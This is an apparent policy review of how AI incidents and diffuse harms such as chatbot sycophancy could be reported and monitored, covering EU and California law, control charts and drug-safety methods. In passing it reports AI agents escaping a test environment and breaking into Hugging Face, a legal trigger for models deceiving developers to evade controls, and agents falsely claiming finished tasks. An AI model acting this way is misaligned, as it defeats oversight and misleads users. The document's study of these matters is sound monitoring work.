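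The team later rated the deepfakes Level 4 to 5 in aggregate, because the pattern covers millions of images. At the peak rate, users would have made a million in just over six days. The team gives no aggregate level for the chatbot case. The most likely explanation is that the scale's written descriptions gave Level 3, but the team judged the whole pattern to be more severe. That view is reasonable, but it means the assessors escalated these incidents on their own judgement, and another team using the same criteria could have stopped at an alert. The two Russian cases raise a similar doubt. The team says it escalated them because of their pattern, spread and irreversibility, a route that the published rule doesn't include.

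The trouble is partly that the severity scale doesn't describe distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity well. Gomez and colleagues also suggest adjusting severity for the person affected, since a fake sexual image is worse when it shows a child, and a reply that reinforces a delusion is more dangerous to somebody with psychosis. This sensible change could lift some individual cases over the threshold without any grouping.

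The sample is small, and the same people wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and they recommend repeating the exercise with outside participants. The two Russian cases also overlap, because both include the same entry from the AI Incident Database. More seriously, the sample contains no routine complaints, which shouldn't trigger escalation under a good rule, so the test can't measure how often grouping would cause a false alarm.

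The school shooting shows the drawback of putting causation first. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations, but the company allegedly told nobody. Gomez and colleagues discard the case because the AI was a possible means of detecting the attack and did not cause it. That may be right for a rule about international coordination, but the case is one of the most useful in the set for designing incident response, because by this account the company failed to escalate what its systems had detected.

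### Standing conditions

Gomez and colleagues call the chatbot case a standing condition, a continuing harm that is mild for most people affected and never clearly begins or ends. Their other examples are cumulative manipulation and the slow erosion of reliable information. They distinguish it from a hazard, which might cause harm in future, because the harm is already happening.

An escalation rule handles such a condition badly. If the assessor repeats the exercise a week later, the chatbots are still available everywhere and some users are still in distress, so the case meets the criterion for spread again, as it will every week after that. Officials learn nothing from the hundredth report that they didn't learn from the first, but if they make an exception to stop the reports, they lose sight of a harm that they consider a priority.

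Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions invisible to their framework, even though it escalated one. This is consistent because an assessor using the criteria can notice the condition once but can't tell a bad month from an ordinary one. The team would instead act on abnormal changes in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, an approach they call tolerance-based monitoring.

Their dilemma is less severe than they make it sound. A permanent trigger would do no damage if an authority escalated a standing condition once, kept the file open and reviewed it at set intervals. A rule that catches only the deaths and hospital admissions within a standing condition would also give officials some warning, though late.

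The team also misdescribes two findings. It says OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 per cent of weekly users covers suicidal thinking, but OpenAI counted that separately and found about twice the share. It also implies that the rise in risky Claude conversations came from Anthropic's sample of 1.5 million, but Sharma and colleagues found it in a different set, which users had rated. Neither error undermines the argument, but anyone who used the team's figures as a baseline would have the wrong numbers.

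### Data, definitions and triggers

Suppose a legislature orders companies to report whenever a chatbot seriously harms the mental health of more than 1,000 people in a month. The law sets a precise number but doesn't define serious harm. OpenAI counts users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, while Anthropic rates conversations for their potential to disempower users, so nobody can add the two figures. Linking conversations to diagnoses would also require combining the companies' records with those of hospitals. Companies might therefore never file a report under this law, however many people were ill.

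Gomez and colleagues describe this as three layers, in which definitions depend on data and triggers depend on definitions. A gap in one layer disables those after it. They argue that legislators who write the trigger first cover harms that already have good definitions, such as deaths and property damage, but miss psychological harm.

The team also uses the chain to argue for mandatory reporting. AI developers are usually the only people who can see the early signs of a problem, and they have the least incentive to report it. Even full access to every developer's records would sometimes not be enough. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and the team thinks pooled company data would not have revealed the pattern.

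The order of the first two layers is debatable. Data come first in the chain, but the team recommends agreeing on categories of harm before starting continuous monitoring. The recommended order is better for chatbot harm, because a company has to decide what counts as a sign of distress before it can count the users who show one. An early count will probably show where the definition is poor, and the company will then have to revise both the definition and the count.

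### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The ten incidents went through the team's own criteria, so its criticisms of actual laws come from reading them. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, a guide in a Polish business newspaper, lists them:

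- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Gomez and colleagues are right that a harmful outcome generally has to occur first, and that the Act has no procedure for adding up small cases. They don't discuss the Act's separate two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several countries. That provision covers harm to many people at once, but only when there is a breach of the law, and a case involving an over-agreeable chatbot may not include one.

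The Act handles incidents with a hidden start quite well, because the reporting deadline runs from when the provider learns of the incident. The provider doesn't need to know when the fault began. It must report once it finds a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

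The team's main legal example is a poor fit for chatbots. The team cites Article 73 of the EU AI Act as a rule that misses psychological harm, but it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An ordinary chatbot usually falls outside it, whether its harm is sudden or gradual. The team also describes the law as it stood in April 2026. In July, an amendment delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 73's start date was 2 August 2026, but it will probably have little practical effect until the other duties apply.

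In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission invited comments on how to apply Article 73. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. A decline like Claude's in 2025 might count as a malfunction, but it would be a serious incident only if it led to one of the four harms.

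Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes one system, one occurrence and simple cause and effect. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that pushed prices up by reacting to one another. Their main concern is a different problem, interactions between systems, so they give Gomez and colleagues some independent support on cumulative harm.

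The Act also relies less on events than the team suggests. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release, and Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* describes how Spain's AI regulator expects them to do so, with performance indicators, logs and automatic alerts. Those alerts go to the people supervising the system. Article 73 doesn't require providers to warn the authorities when an indicator worsens but nobody has yet come to serious harm.

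OpenAI's duty to report on ChatGPT comes from another part of the Act, Article 55(1)(c), which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The draft guidance doesn't cover this duty, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). A Code of Practice fills in some of the detail and names four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Gomez and colleagues place psychological harm under manipulation, an awkward category for a chatbot that agrees too much because users like agreement.

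Companies have begun to use this procedure. OpenAI filed a report about its own AI agents in 2026, as The Next Web describes in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the hijacking before OpenAI or the EU's AI Office did, which fits the team's warning that the value of a reporting duty depends on the quality of the data behind it.

Under these rules, a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot could count as a serious incident if the provider found a probable link between the two. Signs of distress in half a million users would not count, at least until someone connected the chatbot to serious harm in particular people.

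### California's threshold

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident.

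This agrees with the team's claim that only one of California's triggers works before harm occurs. But Gomez and colleagues give the impression that an incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. Those figures define a catastrophic risk. A developer must also report a loss of control that injures one person. (The team cites section 1107 of the Labor Code, which contains the law's whistleblower protections, and gives subdivision (d) for a definition that FindLaw shows at (c).)

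The team is right that SB 53 doesn't add cases together. Counsel Stack's *Whistleblower Protections* quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires the deaths or damage to come "from a single incident". But removing those words still wouldn't bring psychological harm from chatbot flattery under the law, because the definition covers only a model that gives expert help with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

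SB 53 can also miss incidents that are easy to date. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August a state official told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026). The attack had a known victim and a clear sequence of events, so the threshold, rather than unclear timing, kept it outside the law. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the same attack was reportable in the EU, though future attacks may not be.

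Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures whether or not anyone is harmed. They also favour periodic reports, which would suit standing conditions. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If they also had to send a quarterly figure for psychological harm, nobody would need to decide when the harm had begun or what should trigger a report. The state would still need staff to read the figures and a threshold for acting on them.

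### Counting related incidents together

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms to report major failures of their computer systems. Gomez and colleagues note that its detailed rules make firms count small, related incidents together when they share a root cause. The thresholds they list include more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of over 24 hours, at least two EU countries affected and losses above €100,000.

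Suppose a bank's payment app fails five times in one spring, each time for a different 3 per cent of its customers. No single failure reaches the 10 per cent threshold. But if the same faulty component caused all five, the bank counts them together, and the total of 15 per cent exceeds the threshold.

An AI company could use a similar rule for some diffuse failures. The routing error in Claude affected only a small share of requests at first, but it eventually affected about 30 per cent of Claude Code's users, well over DORA's 10 per cent threshold. The rule would have worked less well for the general decline that users described, because it came from several faults that engineers took weeks to identify. An AI version should probably group cases by symptom first and separate them once engineers know the causes.

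DORA's method is harder to apply to standing conditions because it adds up incidents already recorded. A bank's staff know when a payment fails, but staff at a chatbot company don't open a ticket when the model agrees with a user.

### Why event-based duties are worth keeping

A duty tied to an event is easier to enforce than one tied to a gradual decline. A regulator can find out when a company learned of a death and count the days until it filed a report. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, and up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover in the EU, according to Latham & Watkins (2025). A regulator would find it hard to impose such a fine on a company for failing to notice a gradual decline, and a company acting in good faith might not know it had broken the rule.

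Event-based rules can also require a report before any harm occurs. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) draws on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and biological research. Nuclear operators must report any event that sets off certain safety systems, including emergency core cooling. In 2024 one utility reported that a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down. Engineers had decided in advance which faults mattered, so the operator didn't have to judge how serious this one was. Legislators therefore chose to require harm in the AI laws, and they could change that requirement while still basing the rules on events.

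Ortega proposes that before releasing a model, an AI company should set out a structured argument that the model doesn't threaten national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the company would have 24 hours to report it. He designed this for extreme threats, but the same method could set the date on which a gradual failure becomes an incident. If a company claimed that its chatbot endorsed false beliefs in at most 5 per cent of a fixed set of test conversations, a result of 6 per cent would be a reportable incident on the day the test finished, even if ten small updates produced the rise and nobody could say which one began it.

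Ortega admits that companies would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, so that they had less to report. To address this, he suggests that a government agency review the claims before release. To catch flattery, the agency would have to require the company to include a claim about flattery, with a number that a later test could contradict.

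## Control charts and tolerances for model behaviour

Suppose a company claims that its model endorses false beliefs in at most 5 per cent of conversations, and checks this on a fresh sample each week. A result above 5 per cent may mean that the model has changed, or only that the sample contained more difficult conversations than usual. Factories have handled this uncertainty for a century by taking the same measurement at regular intervals and deciding in advance how far it may stray before someone investigates. This method doesn't need a distinct incident to prompt an investigation, but it does need a consistent measurement and a stable baseline, which chatbot companies find hard to maintain.

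### How a control chart works

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with a baseline and limits around it. On the simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, the limits are usually three standard deviations above and below the baseline. The standard deviation measures how much readings vary when nothing has changed. A single reading outside the limits sets off an alarm. If readings are independent and normally distributed, this happens by chance about once in 370 readings, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistics software company SigmaXL. A company that watches only for rises can ignore the lower limit, which halves the false alarms to about one in 740 readings.

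A Shewhart chart judges each reading separately, so ten slightly high readings in a row won't set it off. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up such small excesses:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − k)

Here x(t) is the latest reading and C(t) is the running total, which starts at zero. Each week the company adds the amount by which the reading exceeds the baseline, minus an allowance, k. The total can't fall below zero, so a run of good weeks doesn't offset later bad ones. The alarm goes off when C(t) exceeds a threshold, h. *CUSUM Control Charts*, a manual from the software company JMP, recommends the method for detecting small shifts, including gradual drift.

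The allowance k is usually half the shift the company wants to catch. SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL* gives a typical value of 0.5 standard deviations, which suits a shift of one standard deviation. A smaller k detects slower drift but lets more ordinary variation accumulate. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The averages below assume independent, normally distributed readings, k = 0.5 and a sudden rise.

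| | Shewhart chart, upper limit only | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks between false alarms | 740 | 340 | 930 |
| Weeks to detect a rise of 1 standard deviation | 44 | 8 | 10 |
| Weeks to detect a rise of 3 standard deviations | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Raising h from 4 to 5 almost triples the time between false alarms and delays detection of the smaller rise by only two weeks. In general, the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h, as *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains, while the detection delay grows roughly in proportion to h. For a large jump, such as OpenAI's April 2025 update, the Shewhart chart is just as good.

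A very high threshold can delay the alarm. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness in clinical risk models, tried CUSUM thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations in 48 runs. In one group of patients the highest threshold gave no false alarms, but a slow alarm lets a degraded model go on scoring patients. The average delay also makes a high threshold look better than it is, because the average excludes runs in which the alarm never goes off. The study recommends no default threshold and advises hospitals to weigh the clinical harm of a delay against the work of reviewing a false alarm.

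### A slow rise, week by week

Suppose a company samples a million users each week, and its classifier normally flags 700 of them for possible signs of psychosis or mania. If users are independent, the standard deviation of the weekly count is about 26.5. Suppose the expected count then begins to rise by 7 a week. An allowance of k = 0.5 standard deviations is about 13 users, and a threshold of h = 5 standard deviations is about 132.

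| Week | Expected count | Excess over 700 | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 707 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 714 | 14 | 1 |
| 4 | 728 | 28 | 23 |
| 6 | 742 | 42 | 74 |
| 7 | 749 | 49 | 110 |
| 8 | 756 | 56 | 152 |
| 12 | 784 | 84 | 394 |

The CUSUM passes its threshold in week 8. The Shewhart chart's limit is 79 users above the baseline, which the expected count doesn't reach until week 12.

Real counts would scatter around this path, and a high week can set off either alarm early. With that scatter, the Shewhart chart will more likely than not go off by week 9 and the CUSUM by about week 7, so the CUSUM's practical advantage is closer to two weeks than four.

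The standard deviation of 26.5 is probably also too low. Exams, holidays and news events affect many users at once, so weekly counts are likely to vary more than they would if users were independent. If the true standard deviation were 50, limits based on 26.5 would produce frequent false alarms. With limits based on 50, the expected path would reach the CUSUM's threshold in week 12 and the Shewhart limit in week 22. A company should estimate the standard deviation from its own past weekly counts, preferably a full year of them.

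Investigators can also use the CUSUM to estimate when the rise started. They look back to the most recent week when the total was zero, which is week 1 in this example. With real data the estimate could be several weeks out, and it doesn't identify a cause, but investigators can use it to decide which releases to check first. OpenAI had no comparable record in spring 2025 because it lacked sycophancy scores for its earlier updates.

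### What happens when the baseline moves

Many monitoring systems compare each reading with recent ones. If the company resets its baseline every week to the average of the previous four weeks, the baseline rises with the count but trails it by two and a half weeks. The expected excess over the baseline therefore settles at 2.5 × 7, or 17.5 users. It never reaches the 79-user limit, even though the expected count rises by 52 per cent in a year, to 1,064. Random variation would push the count over the limit in roughly one week in fifty, but the next week would probably look normal again and staff might well dismiss the alarm.

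A CUSUM does somewhat better with the moving baseline, because the excess of 17.5 is slightly more than the allowance of 13. The total grows by about four a week and passes the threshold in week 34. If the count rose by 5 a week instead of 7, the excess would settle at 12.5, below the allowance, and the expected total would stay at zero even though the count would be 37 per cent higher after a year.

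The maker of the ten-update chatbot made the same mistake by comparing each version only with the previous one. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) allows monitors to compare a model's responses with either the previous period or the original baseline. A company should do both, since the first comparison isolates the effect of the latest change and the second shows the total change since the baseline.

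A fixed baseline can become outdated for legitimate reasons, such as a chatbot becoming available to teenagers. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows that fixed baselines flag legitimate learning, while moving ones miss an adversary that changes slowly enough. The safest policy is to change the baseline only by a recorded decision with a stated reason, and to keep plotting the old series next to the new one.

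### When most of the flags are wrong

So far the example has treated the number of flagged users as the number of people in trouble. But when a condition is rare, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false flags. Suppose 700 of the million users really do show signs of psychosis or mania. The classifier has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, so it flags 560 of them. Its specificity is 99.9 per cent, so it wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other 999,300 users, or about 999 people. Only 36 per cent of the 1,559 flags are correct.

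The problem is easier when the failure is more common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector for AI agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. When it flagged a tenth of runs, it caught 72 per cent of these failures, and half of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that about 7 per cent of the runs were failures, a hundred times the prevalence in the psychosis example.

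A chart can still be useful with false flags, because their number should stay roughly steady while the classifier and the users stay the same. But they make a real increase look smaller. If the number of people in trouble rose by 52 per cent, the number of flags would rise by only about 19 per cent.

A change in the classifier is harder to handle. If an update lowered its specificity from 99.9 to 99.88 per cent, it would wrongly flag 200 more people each week, the same increase in flags that 250 new cases would produce. The chart would appear to show an epidemic although no user had changed, and an update that raised specificity could hide a real epidemic.

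*Who Drifted* (2026) examines the case where a company grades its chatbot's answers with another firm's language model, which changes without notice. The paper proposes that the current grader keep rescoring an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already labelled, alongside live traffic. Since the answers and labels never change, any movement in the scores must come from the grader. The paper also criticises the common practice of repeating a test at the 5 per cent level whenever new data arrive, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm.

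For very rare conditions, an anchor set would have to be huge, because the drop in specificity would add only two false flags on average among 10,000 healthy users, too few to notice. A company that controls its own classifier can more easily run the old and new versions on the same week's users and compare the totals, which would reveal the additional 200 flags without any human labels.

When an alarm goes off, the first thing to check is the classifier, followed by changes in who is using the service and in the model itself. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift can also come from connected tools, the document retrieval system, user feedback or the refusal policy. If the cause remains unclear, the company can pause further releases while it investigates, to avoid introducing more possible causes.

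### Drift detection in language models

In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT and found large differences in behaviour. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes the version name as unchanged, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the versions were explicitly different. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It covered old models at a few points in time, so it couldn't measure how quickly a monitor would detect a change or how often it would raise a false alarm.

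Every hour for more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) and recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply. They compared each set of 24 readings with the 24 before it. They counted a difference as a suspected change if it exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and was also above a fixed minimum. They identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints run by seven providers, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one endpoint this way would cost 14 cents a year.

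The method should reveal an abrupt change within about a day, so it suits failures with a hidden start. But it can't show whether the answers got better or worse, and it could miss slow drift because the baseline moves every hour. Its false-alarm rate on live services is also unknown. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

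Many providers don't reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model using only its visible output, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next-best method of that kind.

Detecting a decline in quality takes longer, because somebody has to judge the answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested a method that supplements a small number of human labels with another model's judgements. The experiment used a small question-answering model and introduced harder questions from step 200. The error risk passed the allowed level at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500, roughly 220 steps later, and an alternative method did so at about step 530. The new method kept its false-alarm rate below the target of 15 per cent, which is lenient.

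Improving the measurement may help more than improving the chart. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM to find where in a text a model starts making things up. With every detector set to the same false-alarm rate, replacing a simple score with a better one cut the detection delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding up the scores with CUSUM cut it by a further 4.5. Across five rounds of training, the best detector's average delay was about 12 tokens.

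The least encouraging results come from long conversations. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three older models 100-turn tasks, such as tracking warehouse stock as deliveries arrived, and used a solver program to work out the correct answer at every turn. When the models saw the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60 per cent to about 10 per cent within roughly twenty turns, even when the questions got no harder. When they saw a verified summary of the current stock instead, their accuracy over the whole task was 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

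Signals that can be measured without knowing the correct answer gave no reliable warning. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, the similarity score for its repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that has settled on a wrong figure can repeat it consistently. The decline also began at the first turn, so the conversations contained no healthy period from which to calculate a baseline. A company that starts charting a model's flattery after it has begun to rise has the same problem.

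To give the detectors a fairer test, Şenol used the conversations with verified summaries, where accuracy held up, and made the questions harder partway through. A CUSUM that tracked accuracy caught only 6 of 18 changes within 33 turns for Llama-3 70B, and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A rule based on logical coherence caught 11 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also gave false alarms in 6 of the 12 unchanged conversations for Llama and 3 of 12 for Gemma.

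Some of the CUSUM's failures came from averaging readings over so many turns that it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a version with a fixed baseline from the first 30 turns. It caught 14 of the 18 changes for Llama, with false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged conversations.

Combining conversations helped most, as the sample-size calculation for Claude's routing error would suggest. In simulations, the smallest drop a monitor could reliably detect was about 50 percentage points with one conversation, 20 with six and 10 with 18. A test on real model output was promising, but it included only two unchanged groups per model. Even if neither group produces a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/2), at 95 per cent confidence).

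These were arithmetic and record-keeping tasks, so the results may not carry over to conversations about someone's marriage. But they suggest that a company can chart a problem across many users long before it can detect that problem in a single conversation.

### Tolerances in banking and software

A control chart can show that a rate has changed, but not whether the rate is acceptable, because a harmful rate can be stable and a real increase can be too small to matter. A tolerance sets the level that requires a response.

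British banks and insurers already set tolerances for disruption. *Operational resilience* (2022), a policy statement from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises these firms, defines an impact tolerance as the maximum tolerable disruption to an important service. Firms must express it as a length of time and can add other measures, such as the volume of interrupted transactions. They set it at the point where further disruption would endanger the firm, an insurer's policyholders or, for some firms, the country's financial stability. They assume a disruption will happen, whatever its cause, and test whether they could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios.

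One provision directly useful for AI is that a service counts as outside its tolerance if it keeps running but its integrity is inadequate. Under that principle, a chatbot that answers everyone but gives bad answers would not count as a working service, although it could on the severity scale in the 2012 NIST guide.

Impact tolerances, which Gomez and colleagues cite as a model for standing conditions, fit them poorly. The Prudential Regulation Authority tells firms to ignore how often disruptions are likely to occur and to limit the damage from "a single disruption", but a standing condition has no single disruption whose length a firm could measure. Gomez and colleagues also cite banks' monitoring of fraud, which is a closer match. Banks expect some fraud every month, compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a tolerance.

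Software teams can use an error budget to add up small failures. The team sets a service-level objective, such as 99.9 per cent of requests succeeding each month. If the service handles a million requests in a month, the budget is 1,000 failures. One outage that causes 600 failures and forty minor faults that cause ten each would together use it up. The team then typically stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service is back within its objective.

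An error budget for the ten-update chatbot might cap the rate of endorsing mistaken claims at five percentage points above January's level. Each update raised the rate by 1.5 points, so the fourth would have exceeded the budget by bringing the total rise to six points. The maker would have had to stop there and fix the flattery, without needing to decide which update was to blame.

LeadDev's *Your incident response wasn’t built for AI* (2026) recommends service-level objectives for AI at three levels. The first covers ordinary availability and speed. The second covers how often the system succeeds at its task, measured continuously on a fixed set of examples. The third covers containment, meaning the share of bad outputs the team catches before users see them and how quickly it can switch off a faulty feature. The article argues that a team building on another company's model can be held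 fully responsible only for containment, because it doesn't control the model's training. This argument doesn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which train their own models.

### A three-step proposal for AI

Gomez and colleagues set out three steps for monitoring standing conditions. First, developers and regulators agree on standard categories of harm, so that different companies' figures measure the same thing. Second, companies measure those harms continuously instead of publishing occasional research snapshots, as they do today. Third, somebody sets the thresholds for a report, which could be a sudden spike above the baseline, an increase that lasts for a defined period, or a rate above a fixed level in a specific category of harm.

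Each kind of threshold corresponds to a different tool: a Shewhart chart detects spikes, a CUSUM chart detects sustained increases, and a tolerance defines the fixed level. The proposal gives no numbers, sampling methods or target false-alarm rates, so a regulator would have to add these before companies could use it. The regulator would also have to require a fixed baseline. Otherwise, a company whose rate of harm rose by half in a year could still comply with the rule on increases.

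Banking offers a precedent for agreeing on categories before setting tolerances. International rules known as Basel II had firms sort their losses into agreed categories, and Gomez and colleagues argue that tolerances became workable only once firms did so consistently. They expect AI baselines to require a long period of data collection, probably from several developers. They warn that setting thresholds first would in effect let each developer choose its own baseline.

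The lack of a common standard is a good reason not to compare companies yet, but each company could start charting now with its own categories. OpenAI, for example, can tell whether its own figure for distress has risen without using Anthropic's definition. Companies could publish their definitions and rescore a sample of old data when a common standard arrives.

Companies that build products on these models can also set their own limits. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests that they specify in advance what counts as unacceptable breakage for each use, run the same tests several times on every new version, and act if the results exceed the limit, such as by changing the prompt or switching to a fallback. These limits protect the product, but they protect its users only if the company includes tests for harm to them.

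### Who sets the tolerance

In the British system, the regulator defines what a tolerance must protect, the firm chooses the number, and the board approves and regularly reviews it. This makes named senior people responsible for the choice, and supervisors can question their reasoning.

The number also depends on whom the tolerance is meant to protect. In an example from the Prudential Regulation Authority, a firm holds securities for investors. After six hours of disruption, customers may suffer harm because they can't settle trades. After eight, damage to the firm's reputation threatens its own safety. Another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, protects consumers, so the firm sets a tolerance for each regulator and can plan around the stricter one. If a chatbot company sets its own limit with nobody representing users, it may choose one that protects the company but is too long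 to prevent harm to users.

There may be no natural point to set the limit for psychological harm. A bank can estimate when a payment outage would begin to threaten its survival, but nothing comparable happens when the share of distressed users passes 0.1 per cent. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds are value judgements and say that legitimate decision-makers should make them. A regulator could set the limit after consulting the public, including clinicians and former users, and require companies to supply the data.

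The most serious objection to a tolerance is that it might excuse harm below the limit. If the limit is 0.1 per cent of users and the rate is 0.09 per cent, a company could say it has met the standard and stop trying to improve. In October 2025, 0.09 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users was 720,000 people. Taking the baseline from current data also treats the existing level of harm as normal.

The usual reply is that companies already accept some level of harm without stating it. Anthropic, for example, set no evident limit on dissatisfaction with its lower effort setting. A published limit at least lets outsiders object that it is too high. But this answers only part of the objection, because a company might prefer an official limit for the very reason that it offers some legal protection.

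A regulator could reduce that danger by stating that exceeding a tolerance adds duties and staying within it removes none. A suicidal user would still need an immediate response in a week when the overall rate was low. The regulator could also lower the limit on a schedule as models improve. A limit on distressed users might encourage the company to turn them away, which is another reason to apply the limit to substandard replies.

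An overall tolerance can also hide harm to a small group. LeadDev gives the example of a fault that affects 3 per cent of requests, nearly all from one group of customers, and is too small to stand out in the overall average. The same could happen to teenagers. If they make up 5 per cent of the million users in the weekly sample, about 35 of the 700 flags would normally be theirs. If that number doubled, the total would rise by only 1.3 standard deviations, well within the limits. On a separate chart for teenagers, the same increase would be almost six standard deviations and would set off an alarm at once.

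Giving each group its own chart increases the number of false alarms. With a Shewhart chart for each of twenty groups, a company would get a false alarm about every 37 weeks, compared with every 740 weeks for a single chart. That is a modest amount of work for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Charting thousands of small groups would be much harder to manage, so somebody has to decide which groups get their own chart. There is a strong case for including teenagers and people with a history of psychosis. The company may be able to estimate a user's age, but it usually won't know about a diagnosis, and asking would create a new privacy risk.

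## Surveillance of scattered reports in drug safety and public health

A control chart works only when a company already knows what to measure. Drug regulators often have to detect harms that nobody expected, using reports from doctors and patients who have each seen one case. A single report proves little, because someone who has a heart attack a week after starting a new pill might have had it anyway, just as a ChatGPT user who became deluded might have become deluded without ChatGPT. Regulators have spent decades learning to combine such reports, and researchers have begun to apply similar methods to AI.

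### From a report to a warning

Trials before approval typically involve a few thousand patients, so they can easily miss a side effect that affects one person in 50,000. Once a drug is on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers send regulators reports of suspected side effects. These are called spontaneous reports because they are made outside any organised study. The sender doesn't have to show that the drug caused the illness.

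Regulators search the pooled reports for a signal, a pattern that suggests a new link between a drug and an illness and is worth investigating. Assessors then read the reports behind it to check whether the illness began after the patient took the drug, whether it faded when the patient stopped, and whether something else could explain it. They also look for the same pattern in trials and medical records. If the evidence supports the link, the regulator can require a warning on the label, restrict the drug to certain patients or take it off the market.

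Statistics play a supporting part in this surveillance. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates it in the EU, and the signals module of its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* covers roles and procedures and leaves the statistics to an addendum.

Manufacturers also write periodic safety reports, which weigh a drug's benefits against its risks whether or not anyone has found a signal. In the EU, these reports are due by default every six months for a drug's first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. Scheduled reviews would also suit an ongoing problem such as chatbot-related distress.

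### The proportional reporting ratio

One simple way to look for signals is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which EMA's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006) covers. It compares how large a share of a product's reports concern one kind of event with the same share for other products:

PRR = (a / A) / (c / C)

Here a is the number of reports of the event for the product, and A is the total number of reports about the product. The letters c and C stand for the same two counts for the other products.

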